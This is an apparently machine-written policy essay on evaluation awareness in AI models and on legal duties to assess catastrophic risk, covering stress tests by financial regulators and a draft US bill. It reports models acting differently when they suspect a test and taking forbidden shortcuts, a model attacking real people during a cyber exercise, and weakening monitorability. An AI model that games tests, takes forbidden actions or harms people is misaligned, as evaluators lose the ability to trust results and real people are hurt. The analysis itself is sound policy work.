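Suppose a model takes some forbidden action in 10% of real tasks, where it never suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 96% of test runs. If suspicion has no effect, the rate in tests will also be 10%. If suspicion halves the rate, tests will show 5.2%. If suspicion stops the behaviour altogether, they will show 0.4%, or 4 cases in 1,000 runs instead of 100. More runs would narrow the margin of error around the 0.4% but wouldn't bring it closer to the real rate of 10%.

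So the effect of a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters more than how common that suspicion is. Anthropic used tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal states and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the choices changed, or in which direction.

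Recognising a test may worsen a model's results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's actual purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose worsened them. A model might ignore a warning because it takes the exercise for a test of persistence. Hsu and Arnesen did this work for OpenAI, which would benefit if tests made its models look worse than they are, but the finding is still a good reason not to assume that models always look better when they recognise a test.

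A small experiment suggests that models sometimes behave better when told they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". For the previous version, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one artificial task. Its result is also compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line revealed what the test measured as well as that it was a test.

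Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They also found that it often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

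They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A developer shouldn't be able to dismiss a failure by saying the model knew it was a test. A failure therefore deserves more weight than a pass, as it does when a climate scenario is too mild.

The difficulty also affects Chinese models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that their test recognition rose from near zero to close to American levels within a few months.

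Developers can make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details and has the new model respond in the same situations. According to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, the results have already informed deployment decisions. The method should work well for faults that show up in ordinary use, but it is less suited to catastrophic risk, because someone trying to build a weapon may appear in one conversation in many millions, or in none of those the developer replays.

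Another safeguard is to monitor the model after release, usually by having a second AI model read its actions and written reasoning. That would catch some behaviour that tests missed. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A legal duty that relies on a single round of tests before release will therefore become less informative as models improve, unless regulators also require realistic tests and monitoring after release.

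### Who has the power to ask

The charge that an agency has overstepped its powers mostly fails where a statute names the risk, as laws in California, New York and the EU do. People can still argue that Congress, not the states, should decide the matter.

New York is unusual because its financial supervisor, the Department of Financial Services, has clear authority over a subject far from its usual work. The better objection is about expertise, since knowing how to check an insurer's reserves does little to prepare a supervisor to judge whether an AI model could help someone make a virus.

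In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee called for AI stress tests, to be run by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the tests would prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems. Witnesses had warned the committee that trading programs might all sell at once, and that too many firms depended on a few American cloud and AI providers, according to The Paypers' *FCA and Bank of England urged to adopt AI stress tests*. The committee accused the regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach.

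The FCA said it would examine the findings but repeated its view that rigid AI-specific rules might not keep pace with the technology. The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA then sent formal replies, which the committee published on 16 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

The Bank rejected the accusation. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, deputy governor Breeden (2026) agreed that stress tests and scenarios were useful for AI, and said the Bank was already analysing how AI might affect the economy and financial markets. The Bank planned to cover a wide range of AI outcomes in its broader stress tests, though Breeden did not promise a separate one for AI. It also planned to add AI scenarios to its tests of how firms cope with cyberattacks and breakdowns, and was working with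 foreign counterparts to simulate when AI trading agents might act as a herd.

All of this fits the Bank's job of protecting financial stability. Breeden's letter cites the growing debt behind AI investment and falls in software companies' shares earlier in 2026, so the possible losses are much nearer than most climate losses. A crash in AI shares could plausibly meet Waller's test for climate risk, that a threat be near and large enough to damage the wider economy.

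But these exercises would reveal almost nothing about catastrophic AI risk. A bank could survive a simulated crash caused by trading programs even if the programs' developer was about to release a model that helps people make weapons. The Bank can test what AI might do to banks, but it would need different powers and staff to judge whether a model was safe for the public.

The mandate objection would apply again in full if the Bank used financial rules to influence which AI gets built. Suppose a bank has lent heavily to data centres. A supervisor can reasonably ask it to hold more capital because the centres might lose half their value if demand for AI disappoints. But if the supervisor asks for more capital because it considers the models trained there dangerous to humanity, it is making AI policy through a banking rule, even if its fears are justified. As with loans to oil companies, the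 test is whether the requirement is based on the lender's likely losses or the borrower's effect on the world.

### From a report to a power to block

A scenario duty in a law written for AI can also overreach. A government might require developers to describe how their models could cause a catastrophe, then use the descriptions to favour one kind of model or one company over another. To prevent this, the law can limit what officials may do with the descriptions.

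A draft US bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also let evaluators work without a licence and would override some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

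The court requirement protects companies from officials who dislike them or their products. It also puts the burden of proof on the government, which has less information than the company. OpenAI slowed Astra because it could not rule out a critical capability. Under the draft, a government with the same evidence would probably lose in court, because being unable to rule out a danger does not prove that it is imminent. In the earlier hypothetical example, the developer's estimate was so wide that no court could call the risk imminent, although its upper end, one attack in 10 years, would alarm almost anyone.

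As a middle course, a regulator could order a short delay when a model fails a test its developer agreed to in advance, but would need a court's approval for a longer one. The regulator would have to prove only that the model failed, and the developer would know beforehand what counted as failure.

### The case for and against a legal duty

The best argument for a duty is that companies are least likely to keep voluntary promises when doing so would hurt their business most. A company that delays a model while its rivals go ahead may lose customers without making the world much safer. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks let a company relax its standards if competitors do, so one careless developer can lower the standard for others. A law that applies to every developer removes part of that pressure. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how such a law turns out, but in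 the Mythos Preview system card it called the lack of stronger safety mechanisms across the industry "alarming".

Cost is a serious objection for small developers. If the work requires a team that costs $3 million a year, that is 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 15% for one with $20 million. California largely avoids this problem with its revenue threshold of $500 million. The EU's presumption depends on computing power alone, so it will cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, unless officials raise the threshold.

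Exempting small developers has its own drawback. A small company could download a powerful, openly available model and remove its safeguards without doing enough training to fall under either law. Legislators could give such companies a lighter duty than writing a full framework, for example running a common test that a public body supplies.

Opponents also fear that catastrophic scenarios will distract from harm that AI is already doing, such as fraud, unfair loan decisions and bad advice to vulnerable people. There is some evidence for this. The frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own, and according to the 2025 critique of OpenAI's framework, it covered only a small minority of AI risks. Regulators have limited staff, so experts who review pandemic scenarios have less time for borrowers' complaints.

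The two kinds of work overlap in places. The Hugging Face hack harmed a company and suggested what a more capable model might do, so better containment would help with both. The Treasury Committee asked for stress tests and consumer protection guidance in the same report. But a duty to assess catastrophic risk won't make a lender explain why its software refused someone a mortgage. That needs a separate rule, and legislators can't count passing the catastrophic-risk duty as progress towards it.
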